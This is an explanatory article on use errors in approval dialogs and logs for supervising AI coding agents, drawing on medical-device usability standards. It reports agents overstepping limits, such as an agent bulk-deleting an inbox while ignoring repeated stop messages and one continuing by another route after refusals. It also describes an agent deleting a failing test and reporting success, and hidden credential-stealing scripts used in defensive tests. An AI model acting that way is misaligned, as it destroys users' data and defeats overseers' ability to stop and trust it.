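# Use errors in interfaces for supervising AI agents

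## Use errors in supervising AI agents

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task by taking actions such as running commands on a computer, editing files, sending messages and spending money. Agents sometimes take wrong actions, so most of them let a person see what they are doing and stop it. A use error in supervising an agent occurs when a person allows a harmful action, or fails to notice or stop one, partly because of the interface's design. The term comes from medical-device engineering, where regulators have published guidance for more than twenty years on use errors with infusion pumps and ventilators.

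### A command waiting for an answer

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to find out why the tests for a web shop fail. After reading files for a few minutes, the agent asks for permission to run a command. A box on the screen shows the command, `git clean -fdx`, and a note that the agent wants to clear out old build files. The developer can choose "yes", "yes, and don't ask again" or "no". Git keeps the history of the project's code, and this command deletes everything in the project folder that Git does not track. That includes the old build files, but also the local settings file with the passwords for the payment service. Developers keep that file out of Git on purpose, and there may be no other copy.

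An approval dialog, also called a permission prompt, pauses the agent until a person allows or refuses its next action. It usually shows the exact command, or the name of a tool with its inputs. Because the dialog appears before the action, a refusal causes only some delay. But the person has to work out the consequence of the action without help.

If the agent then changes the code, the developer will probably look at a diff, a display of the lines that a change adds to and removes from a file. A reviewer who spots a defect there can still keep it out of the finished product. This protection is limited because the agent may already have run the new code while testing it, and because the reviewer has to infer from the text what the code will do when it runs.

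An action log records the agent's steps, often with the agent's own commentary and summaries. A person who reads it during a long task can stop the remaining steps. Reading it afterwards mostly helps with repair. For example, the developer learns that the settings file is gone and that somebody must issue new passwords.

All of these depend on the permission mode, a setting that sets which actions run freely, which need approval and which the software blocks. It takes effect first because it determines whether a dialog appears at all. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes how two widely used coding agents control permissions. Anthropic's Claude Code has rules that allow, deny or require approval for particular tools, commands, file paths and web domains, and an automatic mode in which a model reviews actions. OpenAI's Codex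 combines approval modes and fixed policies with a sandbox, a closed-off part of the operating system that limits what a command can reach. Choosing "yes and don't ask again" stores an allow rule, which lets a class of actions run without a new prompt.

### What the device engineers mean by use error

The US Food and Drug Administration's guidance for manufacturers, *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016), sets four conditions for a use error. The user acts, or fails to act, in a way the manufacturer did not expect. The result differs from what the user expected. Device failure is not the sole cause. The result led, or could have led, to harm. A developer who approves `git clean -fdx` to delete build files, and loses passwords as well, meets all four conditions.

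IEC 62366-1, the international usability standard for medical devices, defines use error more broadly. A use error is an act or omission whose outcome differs either from what the manufacturer intended or from what the user expected, according to the wording that MHRA's *Guidance on applying human factors and usability engineering to medical devices* (2021) reproduces for British manufacturers. The outcome need not be harmful. The notes to the definition add that users may be unaware of the error, that being unable to complete a task counts as a use error, and that a malfunction that causes an unexpected result does not.

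That last note is hard to apply to agents. When a person approves a harmful command, the agent has usually already gone wrong by proposing it. If any fault in the agent excluded an event, few use errors would remain to study. FDA's wording works better because it excludes only events caused solely by device failure. For agents, a use error is an action, or a failure to act, that differs from what the designer expected and leads to a result the user did not intend, where a malfunction is not the sole cause.

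The definition also assumes that the designer expected something specific from the user. A company that adds an approval dialog presumably expects people to read the command, compare it with the task and refuse if the two do not match. If the company expects only a click, then approving a disastrous command does not depart from what it expected, and the dialog provides no protection.

FDA's *Human Factors Considerations* associates correct use with safe and effective results, and use error with unsafe or ineffective ones. A developer who refuses every request avoids losing a settings file but doesn't get the tests fixed, which is an ineffective result. Correct use of an approval dialog therefore includes approving harmless requests that serve the task.

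IEC's amended standard, *Medical devices* (2020), counts both correct use and use errors as "normal use". Abnormal use is a conscious, deliberate act or omission that violates normal use and that the manufacturer has no further reasonable means of controlling through the interface. IEC's examples are reckless use, sabotage and deliberate disregard of safety information. FDA's 2016 definition used the phrase "violative or reckless use or sabotage". Its August 2026 revision is close to the IEC wording, according to a summary by the human factors consultancy Research Collective.

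Under the standard, manufacturers assess and reduce the risks of use errors. They can identify abnormal use through the same process, but they do not assess or reduce its risks that way, so classifying a behavior as abnormal use excuses the interface designer from dealing with it.

That is also why these fields write "use error" where most people would write "user error". Johner Institut, a German consultancy for device makers, points out that IEC 62366-1 uses only the term "use error", because usability engineering aims to reduce the errors that poor design produces rather than blame the user. *Understanding the Limits of Patient Safety Classification Systems*, a critique of how hospitals classify incidents with health software, argues that even "use error" can push responsibility onto individuals when it is a box to tick, since it records what the person did and leaves out the screen, the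 workload and the pressure to hurry. The warning also applies to agents, because an incident report entry such as "Developer approved the command" can be true without identifying anything a designer could change.

### Kinds of error

The FDA models device use as a loop in which a person perceives information, interprets it and decides what to do, acts on the controls, and then perceives the device's response. Errors can occur at each step.

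In a failure of perception, the information never reaches the person. A long command runs past the edge of the dialog, and the part that deletes files is out of sight. In a failure of understanding, the developer reads `-fdx` perfectly well and does not know that the `x` extends the deletion to files Git has orders to ignore. In a failure of action, the developer means to refuse, but "yes" is the preselected answer, and the Enter key that was going to finish a chat message lands on the dialog instead. *Usability of Rapid Cholera Detection Device (OmniVis) for Water Quality Workers* applies the same scheme to a water-testing kit. Its researchers logged 70 errors over 25 field trials, and put wrong use of the app under perception and wrong use of the test kit under cognition. (They still call them user errors.)

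A separate vocabulary, from the psychologist James Reason, sorts errors by what the person intended. As *What do family physicians consider an error?* summarizes it, slips are failures of attention that show in a person's actions, lapses are failures of memory, and a mistake is the use of a wrong plan. The stray press of Enter is a slip. A developer who grants an agent broad access for an afternoon's job and forgets to withdraw it has had a lapse. A developer who approves anything that begins with `git`, believing that version control can restore whatever a Git command deletes, is making a mistake, and will keep making it even when paying full attention. Safety engineers usually add violations, which are deliberate departures from a rule. For example, if a team requires two people to review any change to payment code, a developer who merges the agent's change alone because it is Friday evening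 commits a violation.

These labels can be hard to tell apart. According to Johner Institute, the 2015 edition of IEC 62366-1 dropped its predecessor's error taxonomy partly because the distinctions were not always clear or helpful. The institute gives the example of a person who enters a laboratory value in the wrong unit, either because they did not look properly or because they did not know that the units differ. The two cases look the same to an observer, as do the developer who skipped over the `x` and the developer who saw it but did not know what it did. A highlighted flag might help the first developer, while the second would need a plain sentence about the lost files. Designers cannot tell from a record of clicks which remedy to choose, which is one reason device engineers interview people after a test as well as watching them.

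The remaining categories describe circumstances that make errors likely. An event can belong both to one of these categories and to one of Reason's classes.

A mode error is an action that would have been right if the system had been in a different mode. For example, a developer types a loose thought, "we could probably drop the old customer table", believing the agent will ask before each command. The agent is in a mode that runs commands without asking, and it deletes the table. *Towards a conceptual model for the use of home healthcare medical devices* lists mode confusion among the difficulties people had with a home patient monitor. They did not know which mode it was in because it gave no indication.

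Habituation is a weakening response to something a person sees repeatedly. For example, a developer who has approved forty requests to run tests, all in the same grey box, might look at the forty-first for less time than the first. Approval fatigue is a broader term for any decline in scrutiny as a person answers more requests, whatever the psychological cause. A high approval rate doesn't prove either one, because someone who approves 97 out of 100 requests may have received 97 harmless ones.

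Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output instead of looking for evidence oneself. For example, a developer might read "All tests now pass" at the end of an agent's log and close the task without opening the test file, from which the agent has removed the failing test. *Human Factors Standards and the Hard Human Factor Problems (2020)* discusses related problems with alarms and decision aids, and cites a review of medical devices in which some of these problems affected as much as 6 to 11 percent of user decisions. According to the paper, the causes include the accuracy of the algorithm and the way people adapt to a device over time, as well as interface design. Supervisors have reason to stop checking an agent that is nearly always right.

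### Reflexive approval and "always allow"

Whether a designer is responsible when people approve requests without reading them depends on whether that counts as abnormal use. A company could reasonably argue that it does, and that its interface is not to blame, because the dialog's question is clear, developers are professionals, and nobody forces them to approve.

Johner Institute sets three conditions for abnormal use: the user acts consciously, the act violates normal use, and the manufacturer can hardly control the risk. Reflexive approval mostly fails the first condition because users approve out of habit, without making a decision. Some users do consciously decide to approve every request for a while, but this still fails the third condition because the agent's maker has ways to control the risk. It can stop asking about harmless commands, make destructive ones look different, or run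 commands where they can do little damage. How well these measures work has to be tested, but they are reasonable to try.

Reflexive approval is also a use error because it is foreseeable. FDA's 2016 guidance counts as use-related hazards the ways of using a device that a manufacturer anticipated but did nothing about, such as "inappropriate user habits". ISO 14971, the risk-management standard for medical devices, requires manufacturers to consider misuse that "can result from readily predictable human behaviour", whether intentional or not. Johner Institute interprets an action as reasonably foreseeable once it has happened a single time. Reflexive approval already meets that test, as Yan's paper treats it, based on earlier research, as a known risk of asking about every call.

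Foreseeability alone would not be enough for this conclusion. If a misuse is foreseeable, somebody has to deal with the risk, but whether they should do so through the interface depends on how much control its maker has. Johner Institute's example of foreseeable misuse is a patient who shares single-use lancets with relatives although the instructions forbid it. No redesign of the glucose meter's screen would prevent that. A permission prompt, however, is almost entirely under its maker's control.

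Choosing "Always allow" is deliberate, but it is still normal use. FDA's draft *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions* (2022) defines normal use by the instructions, or by generally accepted practice where a device has none, and pressing a button that the maker put in the dialog fits both. When the choice goes wrong, the developer tends to have misunderstood its scope. The developer thinks the permission covers this command in this project, but the stored rule might cover every command that begins with `git`, in every later session. A dialog that spelled out the rule before saving it would at least give the developer a chance to notice.

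A developer who understands the scope exactly and takes the risk anyway, or who knowingly takes a risk by switching off all prompts against the maker's advice, is harder to classify. An article from Medtec China argues that IEC 62366-1 has a gap here. Its example is a relative who changes the settings on a patient's ventilator, knowing that only a technologist should. This is not normal use, because the relative deliberately breaks the rules, but it is not abnormal use either, because a login screen would have prevented it. An agent's "no prompts" mode fits this description, because the maker could refuse to start it outside a sandbox. It is sensible to treat such cases as the designer's responsibility, because wrongly classing a deliberate risk as a use error wastes some design effort, while wrongly classing a use error as abnormal use removes it from the analysis and people go on making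 it.

The Johner Institute might count more behavior as abnormal use. It includes the case of a hospital technician who disables a respirator's safety alarms because they are distracting. That classification is questionable, because alarms that go off too often are a design problem, and staff can be expected to silence them just as developers can be expected to write a small script that presses yes. Clear cases of abnormal use in supervising agents are few. An example would be an employee who knowingly approves a destructive command to hurt the company. An employer can still hold a careless developer responsible, but common kinds of carelessness belong in the design analysis.

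### An inbox deleted without a prompt

Agents take some harmful actions without any approval. In late February 2026, Summer Yue, whom Krebs on Security (2026) identifies as director of safety and alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, described giving OpenClaw, an open-source agent, access to her email (account reproduced in Willison, 2026). She had told the agent to go through the inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked well on a small test inbox, but on the real one the agent began deleting messages in bulk.

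Yue's screenshots show that at 6:00 p.m. she asked the agent what it was doing. She then wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02, and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent kept issuing commands, including one with a comment about looping until everything old was gone. She could not stop it from her phone, so she ran to the computer that hosted it. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that she killed the running processes there.

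She attributed this to compaction. A language model can hold only a limited amount of text at a time, so when a session exceeds that limit, the agent software replaces the earlier conversation with a shorter version. By her account, her inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and the shorter version left out her instruction.

No approval dialog appeared, so Yue could not have answered one incorrectly. Clearer wording, a highlighted command or a more attentive supervisor would not have affected the deletions. Yan opens with the incident and concludes that an instruction in ordinary language is not necessarily an enforced boundary. "Confirm before acting" worked only if the model followed it, whereas the surrounding software enforces an "ask" rule and pauses the action even when the model has lost the instruction.

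Parts of the incident may still count as use errors. Relying on a chat instruction as if it were a permission setting is a mistake in Reason's sense, and it is easy to make after a successful trial on a small inbox. If a safety researcher makes it, designers should expect other users to make it too. The attempts to stop the agent are harder to classify. Yue did what most people would do, and it had no effect. If the phone connection by design offered no way to interrupt a running agent, IEC's note about being unable to complete a task would make this a use error, although she did nothing wrong. If a stop message should have worked and did not, it was a malfunction. It is unclear from her posts which it was, and the remedies differ. A use error would call for a stop control that people can find and reach from a phone, while a malfunction would call for repairing the existing one.

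## Finding likely errors in a command permission prompt

While a design is still cheap to change, device makers analyze and test it to find use errors and their causes. This is called formative evaluation. FDA's 2016 guidance sets out an order of work that also suits a permission prompt: describe the users and their setting, collect problems known from similar products, break use of the device into tasks, work out which errors could cause serious harm, and then watch a few people use a prototype.

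The developer's web shop is failing its tests. The agent has read some files and now asks to run `python3 scripts/check-deps.py`. The line above the command reads "Check that the project's dependencies are installed". The request seems sensible, because tests can fail when a dependency (an outside package that the shop's code needs) is missing. The developer can answer "yes" (preselected), "yes, and don't ask again for python3", or "no".

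The dialog is invented, but the command is real. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports what it did in a test project. The script read `.env`, where many projects keep passwords, printed some text and tried to connect to outside addresses. The researchers had switched off the network, so nothing got out. On the developer's own computer, a script like this could send the password for the payment service to a stranger.

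### Who answers the prompt, and where

The FDA asks manufacturers to document what users know, how much training they get and what might distract them. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) provide much of this information for software developers. They interviewed 18 practitioners in five countries between June and August 2026 and used the findings to design a survey, which 115 practitioners completed. About 70 percent of the survey respondents had worked in IT for at least six years. Eight respondents had never noticed an agent asking for permission, so the other 107 answered the questions about prompts.

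In a question that allowed several answers, 47.7 percent of respondents said they read requests carefully, 33.6 percent said they skim them, and 20.6 percent said they approve by default. Some 31.8 percent said they check the named file, and 25.2 percent said they focus on the command or title. In the web shop, the file is `check-deps.py` and the title mentions dependencies, so a developer who checks only these will find nothing wrong.

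About three quarters of respondents (76.6 percent) said they check more carefully when an agent wants to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6 percent said they do so when a request is unexpected. The script request looks like an expected, read-only check, and 98.1 percent said they were more comfortable granting read-only access than other permissions. Yet 61.7 percent also said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data. The script changes no files but does its damage by reading the password file. Because the dialog never mentions that file, a developer with a firm rule against sharing passwords can't apply the rule.

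The setting makes careful reading less likely. One interviewee, with three hours left before a delivery, read nothing and only tested the result. Another complained about having to click something "every 10 seconds". A third could not tell what an agent's helper agents were doing when several ran at once. Some interviewees relax when the agent works in a sandbox. This is reasonable if the sandbox blocks scripts from reaching at least one of the passwords and the internet, but a sandbox that allows access to both would not protect the web shop.

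Salerno and colleagues relied on what people said about themselves. In the same survey, 70.1 percent said they pay close attention to permissions, but far fewer said they read requests carefully, so some people seem to think they are paying close attention even when they don't read carefully. The researchers also recruited through their own contacts and online communities, which may have drawn people with strong opinions about permissions. The percentages are a fair guide to habits that a designer should plan for, but they don't measure how often people make errors. They also describe only people who work with software, so a prompt for anyone else would need its own description of users.

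### What has already gone wrong

Device makers look for known problems by searching complaint files, journals and incident databases. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) does something similar for coding agents. ("YOLO mode" is a nickname for running an agent with all approvals switched off.) The paper covers 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of agents misusing their access to files. Of these, 205 came from GitHub, where developers host code and report bugs, and the rest came from social media, product forums, blogs and the US National Vulnerability Database. The paper excludes duplicates and cases in which the user had explicitly requested the destructive action.

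Of the 290 reports, 158 describe confirmed harm, 49 describe a demonstrated way to attack the agent, and 83 describe a weakness with no demonstrated impact. To classify the causes, the researchers first labelled 100 reports by hand. An AI agent then labelled all 290. The researchers compared its labels with their own on the first 100 and reviewed its output by hand, refining the definitions along the way. A report could have several causes. The model contributed to the problem in 168 reports, the software around the model in 218, and the user's review of actions in 105.

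Of those 105 reports, 80 involve users who let actions run without approving each one, and 31 involve prompts that gave the user too little information. Some reports belong to both groups. The two problems require different design work, because a person who has turned off the prompts cannot misread one. The 80 cases are mostly about how many requests people face and how easily they can turn the prompts off, while the 31 are about what the dialog displays.

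One of the uninformative prompts asked for permission to run `python3 setup.py`. This command runs whatever Python code is in the file `setup.py`, but the prompt shows only the file's name. Because `setup.py` is a common name for a script that installs a package, the command looks like a routine installation to a developer. A user who approves it also permits any deletion, download or password theft written into the script.

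A long command can also mislead, by making a small change look like a large one. Zhong and colleagues reproduce a prompt from Codex after a user asked it to replace one word in a file. The prompt showed dense shell code that checked whether the file existed, printed an error if it did not, replaced the word and searched for the result, all to change that one word. The prompt also had an option to stop asking about `sed -i`, a command that edits files in place, and that rule would presumably cover far more files than this one.

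Even a developer who understands every word of a command may not know what it will do. Wu and colleagues give the example of `make clean && make`, which tells a build tool to delete old build files and then compile the program again. A file in the project defines what "clean" deletes. The text of the request is the same in both of their example projects, but the command deletes only the build folder in one and the source code and the project's history in the other.

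The 290 reports can't be used to estimate how often people approve something harmful, because nobody knows how many requests the users answered without trouble. People are probably more likely to post about a wiped drive than a lost afternoon. The total also includes weaknesses without demonstrated impact, so the 31 reports about uninformative prompts can't be counted as 31 harmful approvals. Zhong and colleagues conclude that excessive and uninformative prompts drive users to allow everything. That is plausible, but it is hard to tell from reports whether users had other motives, such as wanting the agent to finish a job overnight.

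The reports are more useful for judging severity. Where the outcome was known, 40 percent of cases involved a loss that the user could not fully recover, while 31 percent were easy to repair. Most users noticed the harm at once, but in 8 percent of the cases where it was known whether the victim had noticed, they still had not. Those cases typically involved the silent theft of passwords or keys, which is also the danger in the web shop.

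### Breaking an approval into steps

Hierarchical task analysis is a method for describing a task in enough detail to find where it might fail. In *Hierarchical Task Analysis*, Annett (2003) traces the method to work he and others did in the 1960s, originally to train people who controlled processes in steel and petrochemical plants. Older methods listed a worker's movements, but Annett and his colleagues started from the worker's goals because people doing complex work reach the same goal by different routes.

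The analyst divides the main goal into subgoals, and divides those again where more detail would help. Each unit, called an operation, has a goal, an input that triggers it, an action, and feedback that shows whether the action worked. In the classic example of hammering a nail, the input is a nail that sticks out, the action is a blow, and the feedback is seeing the nail flush with the wood. A plan sets the order of the operations, which can be a fixed sequence, a choice that depends on conditions, or several operations at the same time.

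Annett advises analysts to agree on the main goal with everyone involved, since designers, supervisors and operators can want subtly different things. An agent's maker might see a permission prompt as a way to obtain consent, while a developer in a hurry might just want to dismiss it. For a safety analysis, the sensible goal is to let an action run only if it serves the assignment and does no unacceptable harm.

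To reach that goal, the developer has to do eight things:

1. notice the prompt
2. recall the assignment
3. identify the action
4. predict its effect
5. compare the effect with what the assignment authorized
6. choose the scope of the permission
7. respond
8. check the result

The plan has branches. A developer who cannot predict the effect should open the script or question the agent, and then try again to predict it. The scope matters only if the comparison is favorable, and the developer can make the final check only after the script has run.

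Writing the task down this way shows that the dialog gives no feedback on the developer's prediction. It closes the same way whether the prediction was right or wrong, and the agent carries on. A developer who has let a script read the payment password may not find out until the bank gets in touch weeks later.

The analyst also needs a rule for when to stop dividing. Annett and his colleague Duncan proposed stopping when the probability of failure multiplied by its cost is acceptably low. Noticing the prompt probably needs no further detail. Predicting the effect does, because it contains a good deal of work:

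- find the file that will run
- read its code
- follow any other scripts that it starts
- list what it reads, changes and sends
- work out whether anyone could undo the changes

This could take several minutes, and the dialog in the example helps with none of it.

Some real prompts help a little. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), users can press Ctrl+E on supported prompts to get an explanation of the command and its risk before it runs. But an explanation based on the command text alone would miss whatever `check-deps.py` contains. The handbook also recommends five questions, including which files, accounts or hosts the command touches and whether anyone can reverse it. These are the right questions, but a busy person has to remember to ask them.

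### Predicting errors systematically

Once the steps are written down, an analyst can use SHERPA, the Systematic Human Error Reduction and Prediction Approach, to look for possible errors in a more structured way than brainstorming. Embrey developed SHERPA in 1986, and the nuclear industry was the first to use it. *Quantitative and Qualitative Prediction of Human Error in Safety Assessments* (Embrey, 1992) describes the procedure under the name Predictive Human Error Analysis and applies it to filling a tanker with chlorine.

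The analyst first classifies each step by the behavior it requires, which can be an action, a check, information retrieval, communication, or a selection among alternatives. Each type has a short list of possible failures. For example, a person can omit a check, leave it incomplete, do it at the wrong time, do the right check on the wrong object, or do the wrong check on the right object. For every credible error, the analyst then notes its consequences, whether a later step would catch it, and how to prevent it.

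In the tanker example, a worker has to verify that the tanker is empty. If the worker skips this check, no later step catches the error, and chlorine escapes when somebody opens the valve. Suggested remedies include weighing the empty tanker and fitting a pressure gauge. The analysis also describes an alarm that sounds at an initial weight and again at the final weight. A worker who mistakes the final alarm for the initial one lets the tanker overfill, so Embrey recommends completely different tones. Users could make a similar mistake when a coding agent shows the same box for a harmless test and for an unknown script.

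The procedure also covers conditions that make errors more likely, such as time pressure, distractions, and poor training or instructions. The tanker workers were well trained, but they were rushed and often distracted, much like the developers whom Salerno and colleagues interviewed.

Later users of SHERPA have added simple ratings. In *Predicting dispensing errors in community pharmacies*, seven participants in three focus groups rated the likelihood and the seriousness of each possible error as low, medium or high. *Human reliability analysis of bronchoscope-assisted percutaneous dilatational tracheostomy*, a study of an operation that opens a patient's windpipe, lists 24 types of error, including making a wrong selection, for instance when setting a patient's alarm limits.

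*Predicting pilot error* (2002), a conference paper on cockpit tasks, calls SHERPA's validation studies encouraging and ranks the method among the best for predicting errors. Approving commands may be harder to analyze. The tanker procedure states which valve the worker should open, so a departure from it is easy to recognize, but developers have no procedure for determining whether `check-deps.py` is harmless. With SHERPA, an analyst can record that the developer did not obtain some information, but not whether the developer saw no need for it, lacked the time or did not know where to look. The original version included a psychological mechanism for each error, but later versions dropped this, so analysts have to interview users to find the reason.

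### From errors to design changes

The table applies SHERPA's error types to the script request. The causes are features of the example dialog or of the software around it.

| Step | Possible error | Cause in the interface | Harm | Design change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice the prompt | Omits the check: does not see that the agent is waiting | The dialog opens in a window behind others | The work stalls, and requests pile up for a hurried answer later | Send a notification that names the task, and never treat silence as consent |
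| Recall the assignment | Retrieves the wrong information: thinks of another agent's task | The original instruction has scrolled away, and several agents use the same box | The developer approves an action that this task did not need | Show the assignment in the user's own words |
| Identify the action | Leaves the check incomplete: reads only the title | The agent's description stands above the command and looks like a fact | The developer approves something other than what the title describes | Show the full command first, label the description as the agent's, and state who last changed the script |
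| Predict its effect | Does not obtain the information: judges the script by its name | The dialog shows neither the code nor its effects | The payment password leaves the computer | Run the script in a closed copy of the project and list what it reads, changes and tries to send |
| Compare with what the assignment authorized | Does the wrong check: asks whether such commands are usual | The question is only "Run this command?" | The developer allows overreach, an action outside the assigned task | Put effects that fall outside the assignment next to it |
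| Choose the scope of permission | Makes the wrong selection: stores a rule for all of `python3` | The broad option sits beside "yes" and does not list what it covers | Later scripts run without any prompt | Offer only one-time approval for programs that can run arbitrary code |
| Respond | Does the right action on the wrong object: Enter lands on "yes" | "Yes" is preselected, and the dialog takes over the keyboard | The script runs although the developer meant to refuse or was typing elsewhere | Preselect nothing, and ignore keys pressed in the first moment |
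| Check the result | Omits the check: accepts "dependencies OK" | The output lists no file reads or connections | Nobody replaces the stolen password | List protected files and outside addresses after every run |

A task is critical if doing it wrongly or not at all could cause serious harm. Seven of the eight steps here are critical, because an error in any of them could expose the payment password or leave the exposure undiscovered. The exception is noticing the prompt, which is not critical provided that the agent actually waits for a response.

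The ranking in the previous paragraph uses severity alone, whereas Annett and Duncan's rule multiplies probability by cost. FDA prefers severity because the probability of a use error is very hard to determine and many errors are discovered only when people use the device. Unlikely errors can also add up when a task is frequent. Embrey calculates that an error with a chance of 1 in 10,000 would cause an accident every two years if workers did the task 5,000 times a year. Suppose a developer answers 50 requests on each of 220 working days, and 1 answer in 10,000 causes serious harm. Each developer would then give about one harmful approval a year, and a company with 100 developers would have about two a week.

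A fault tree, another method in the guidance, works backward from the harm. For the password to reach a stranger, the script must be able to read `.env`, the network must be open, and the developer must approve the request. Blocking any one of these conditions prevents the theft. Better wording in the dialog affects only the developer's approval, while closing the network would prevent the theft even if the developer was inattentive.

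FDA similarly ranks design changes that make the error impossible first, protective measures such as interlocks and warning screens second, and instructions and training last. Removing the option to store a rule for `python3` belongs in the first group, since the guidance specifically recommends removing features that users can select by mistake. The handbook's five questions belong in the last group, with instructions and training.

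The guidance also recommends automating work that people do badly, and predicting what a script will do is an obvious candidate. Wu and colleagues built a system that saves a copy of the agent's working environment, runs the command in that environment with the network off, and records which files the command touched and which connections it attempted. An AI model then compares a short report of these effects with the user's task. If the model blocks the command, the system restores the saved copy. Of 102 tasks with destructive code hidden in a tool, 7.8 percent ended in harm under this system, compared with at least 35.3 percent under each of six existing systems. The system blocked only 1.0 percent of matching tasks with a harmless tool.

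No person made any of these decisions, so the figures show only that the effects contain information that the command text lacks. Finding out whether people decide better when a dialog shows consequences would require comparing dialogs on the same requests. A list of effects could also cause new errors. The report on `check-deps.py` correctly recorded no lasting change to any file, and a developer who read only that line might feel reassured about a script that had just read the passwords. Some scripts also set up code that will run at the next installation or restart, after the trial run has ended. Wu and colleagues tell their model not to assume a command is safe because no effect was observed, and human users would need the same warning in a form they notice.

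Another remedy is to ask about the file instead of the command. Zhong and colleagues built a file system, YoloFS, that can pause a program when it tries to read a protected file and show the user the file's location. It holds back file changes until the user reviews them at the end, so most commands can run without a prompt. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before (99 percent) with fewer interruptions. A question such as "Allow this script to read `.env`?" would let the developer in the web shop apply a rule about passwords without understanding any Python. This approach would not help with files that nobody thought to protect.

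The interviews suggest two more changes. One developer refused several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking and continued in another way. The developer could not tell whether it was still complying with the refusals. Salerno and colleagues therefore propose separate ways to reject one action and to rule out a whole approach, such as anything that requires the password. They also warn against treating repeated approvals as a preference, because people may click "allow" out of fatigue or haste. If the example dialog offered broader permission after twenty quick approvals, it would reinforce the habit of hasty approval that makes the script request dangerous.

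### Trying the prompt on a few people

An analyst who has studied a dialog for a week is a poor judge of how it looks to a developer who reads it for two seconds. FDA says use errors often surprise analysts, so it recommends testing with users. Early tests can use a rough mock-up. In a cognitive walk-through, the tester guides participants through the task and asks what they are thinking. In a simulated-use test, participants work more independently, in realistic conditions but without real danger.

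For the script request, a designer might begin by walking three developers through the dialog. The designer could ask what they expect the script to do, which files they think it will read, and what choosing "don't ask again for python3" would allow later. Wrong answers would point to missing information or unclear wording. These sessions can't show whether developers would normally consider these questions, because the designer raises them.

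The designer could then give eight other developers a copy of the web shop with fake passwords and ask them to get the tests running. The agent would mix the script request in with a series of ordinary ones. The tester would watch without comment and interview each participant afterward. A neutral question such as "What happened there?" is better than "Did you notice that it read the passwords?", which gives the answer away.

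The test should also record close calls, in which a person makes an error and then prevents the harm. A developer who approves the script and interrupts it a second later has revealed a problem, even if no password leaks.

Company staff can take part in formative tests, although their familiarity with the product can make it seem easier to use than it is. Any participant may also be more careful than usual because someone is watching. After each round, the designer changes the dialog and tests it again, since fixing one error can introduce another.

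### How many problems a small test can find

A simple formula often serves to justify small tests. Let p be the probability that one participant runs into a particular problem, and n the number of participants. One participant misses the problem with probability 1 − p. If the participants are independent, all of them miss it with probability (1 − p)^n. The probability that at least one of them reveals it is therefore

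1 − (1 − p)^n

Suppose a quarter of developers would misunderstand "don't ask again for python3", so p = 0.25. The chance that all eight participants in a test avoid the misunderstanding is 0.75^8, or about 0.10, so the test has about a 90 percent chance of revealing the problem at least once. Designers run several small tests instead of one large one because even eight short sessions give such a high chance of finding a problem.

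The result depends heavily on p. If only 1 developer in 100 would make the error, a test with eight participants would have about an 8 percent chance of revealing it, and the designer would need 230 participants for a 90 percent chance. An error that rare could still matter a lot in a dialog that developers answer thousands of times a year.

Using an average value of p also makes the calculation inaccurate when some problems affect many more users than others. Suppose a dialog has many problems, half of which each affect 45 percent of users and half only 5 percent. The average is 25 percent, which would predict that eight participants reveal 90 percent of the problems. They would actually reveal about 66 percent, including nearly all the common problems but only a third of the rare ones.

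FDA objects to three assumptions behind such estimates: that p is fixed and known, that every participant has the same chance of meeting a problem, and that meeting one problem does not affect the chance of meeting another. None of these holds in practice. Developers who write Python every day and developers who never do will misread the script request at different rates, and a designer who recruits only the first group could miss a problem that affects half of the real users.

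The guidance cites an experiment, published by Faulkner in 2003, in which 60 people with varying computer experience used the same software. Samples of five people found about 86 percent of the known problems on average, but the worst sample found only 55 percent. With 15 people, the average rose to 97 percent and the worst result to 90 percent. These percentages don't account for problems that the experiment didn't reveal.

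The formula gives the chance of seeing a problem at least once. Even with a correct value of p, it is not evidence of safety, because it does not measure how often people will make the error in daily use or how much damage will follow. All eight developers could easily refuse the script request if the dialog is good, but they would also all refuse about 6 percent of the time if 30 percent of all developers would have approved it. Estimating a catch rate takes a much larger experiment, such as one that put a single dangerous command before 1,053 developers, and the sample size for the final validation of a dialog needs to be justified separately.

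The formula also covers only errors that the test gives people a chance to make. A test in which eight developers see one suspicious script when they aren't busy cannot show how they would respond to a suspicious web address, or to the same script after two hundred harmless requests.

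## Testing 1,053 developers with one dangerous command

Coding agents ask their users for permission many times a day, but very few of those requests are dangerous, so watching people at work reveals little about how they would answer a dangerous one. An experimenter can instead use a seeded test item, a request known to be harmful that is placed among ordinary ones. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 people each received one such item.

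Anthropic hired the participants through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment made only for the study, not on their own projects. They knew someone was evaluating them, but not which behavior was being tested. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the participant approved it. Approving the prompt did not run the dangerous command, because only the displayed text had changed.

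Anthropic also tested auto mode, Claude Code's automatic reviewer, on the same commands. The participants are "professional testers" in the article's text but developers in the caption of its chart. The article includes no examples of the commands, so readers can't judge how obvious the danger was.

### What the testers and the automatic check blocked

The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6 percent. Their unsafe approval rate, the share of harmful requests that people approve, was 86.4 percent. With this many testers, chance would shift that rate by about two percentage points either way. The automatic check blocked 937 commands, or 89 percent.

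Anthropic also reports that the check blocked 800 commands that the tester approved and allowed 6 that the tester blocked. The other entries in the table follow by subtraction.

| | Check blocked | Check allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If a company had required each command to pass both the person and the check, they would have blocked 943 commands, or 89.6 percent. That is about half a percentage point more than the check alone, which would have blocked 89.0 percent.

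If the testers' catches had been unrelated to the check's, they would have caught about 16 (13.6 percent) of the 116 commands that the check allowed. They caught 6. A shortfall this large would arise by chance less than one time in a hundred. The most likely reason is that some commands looked less dangerous than others, both to the model and to people. This made the testers less useful as second reviewers, because they mostly didn't notice dangers that the check had missed.

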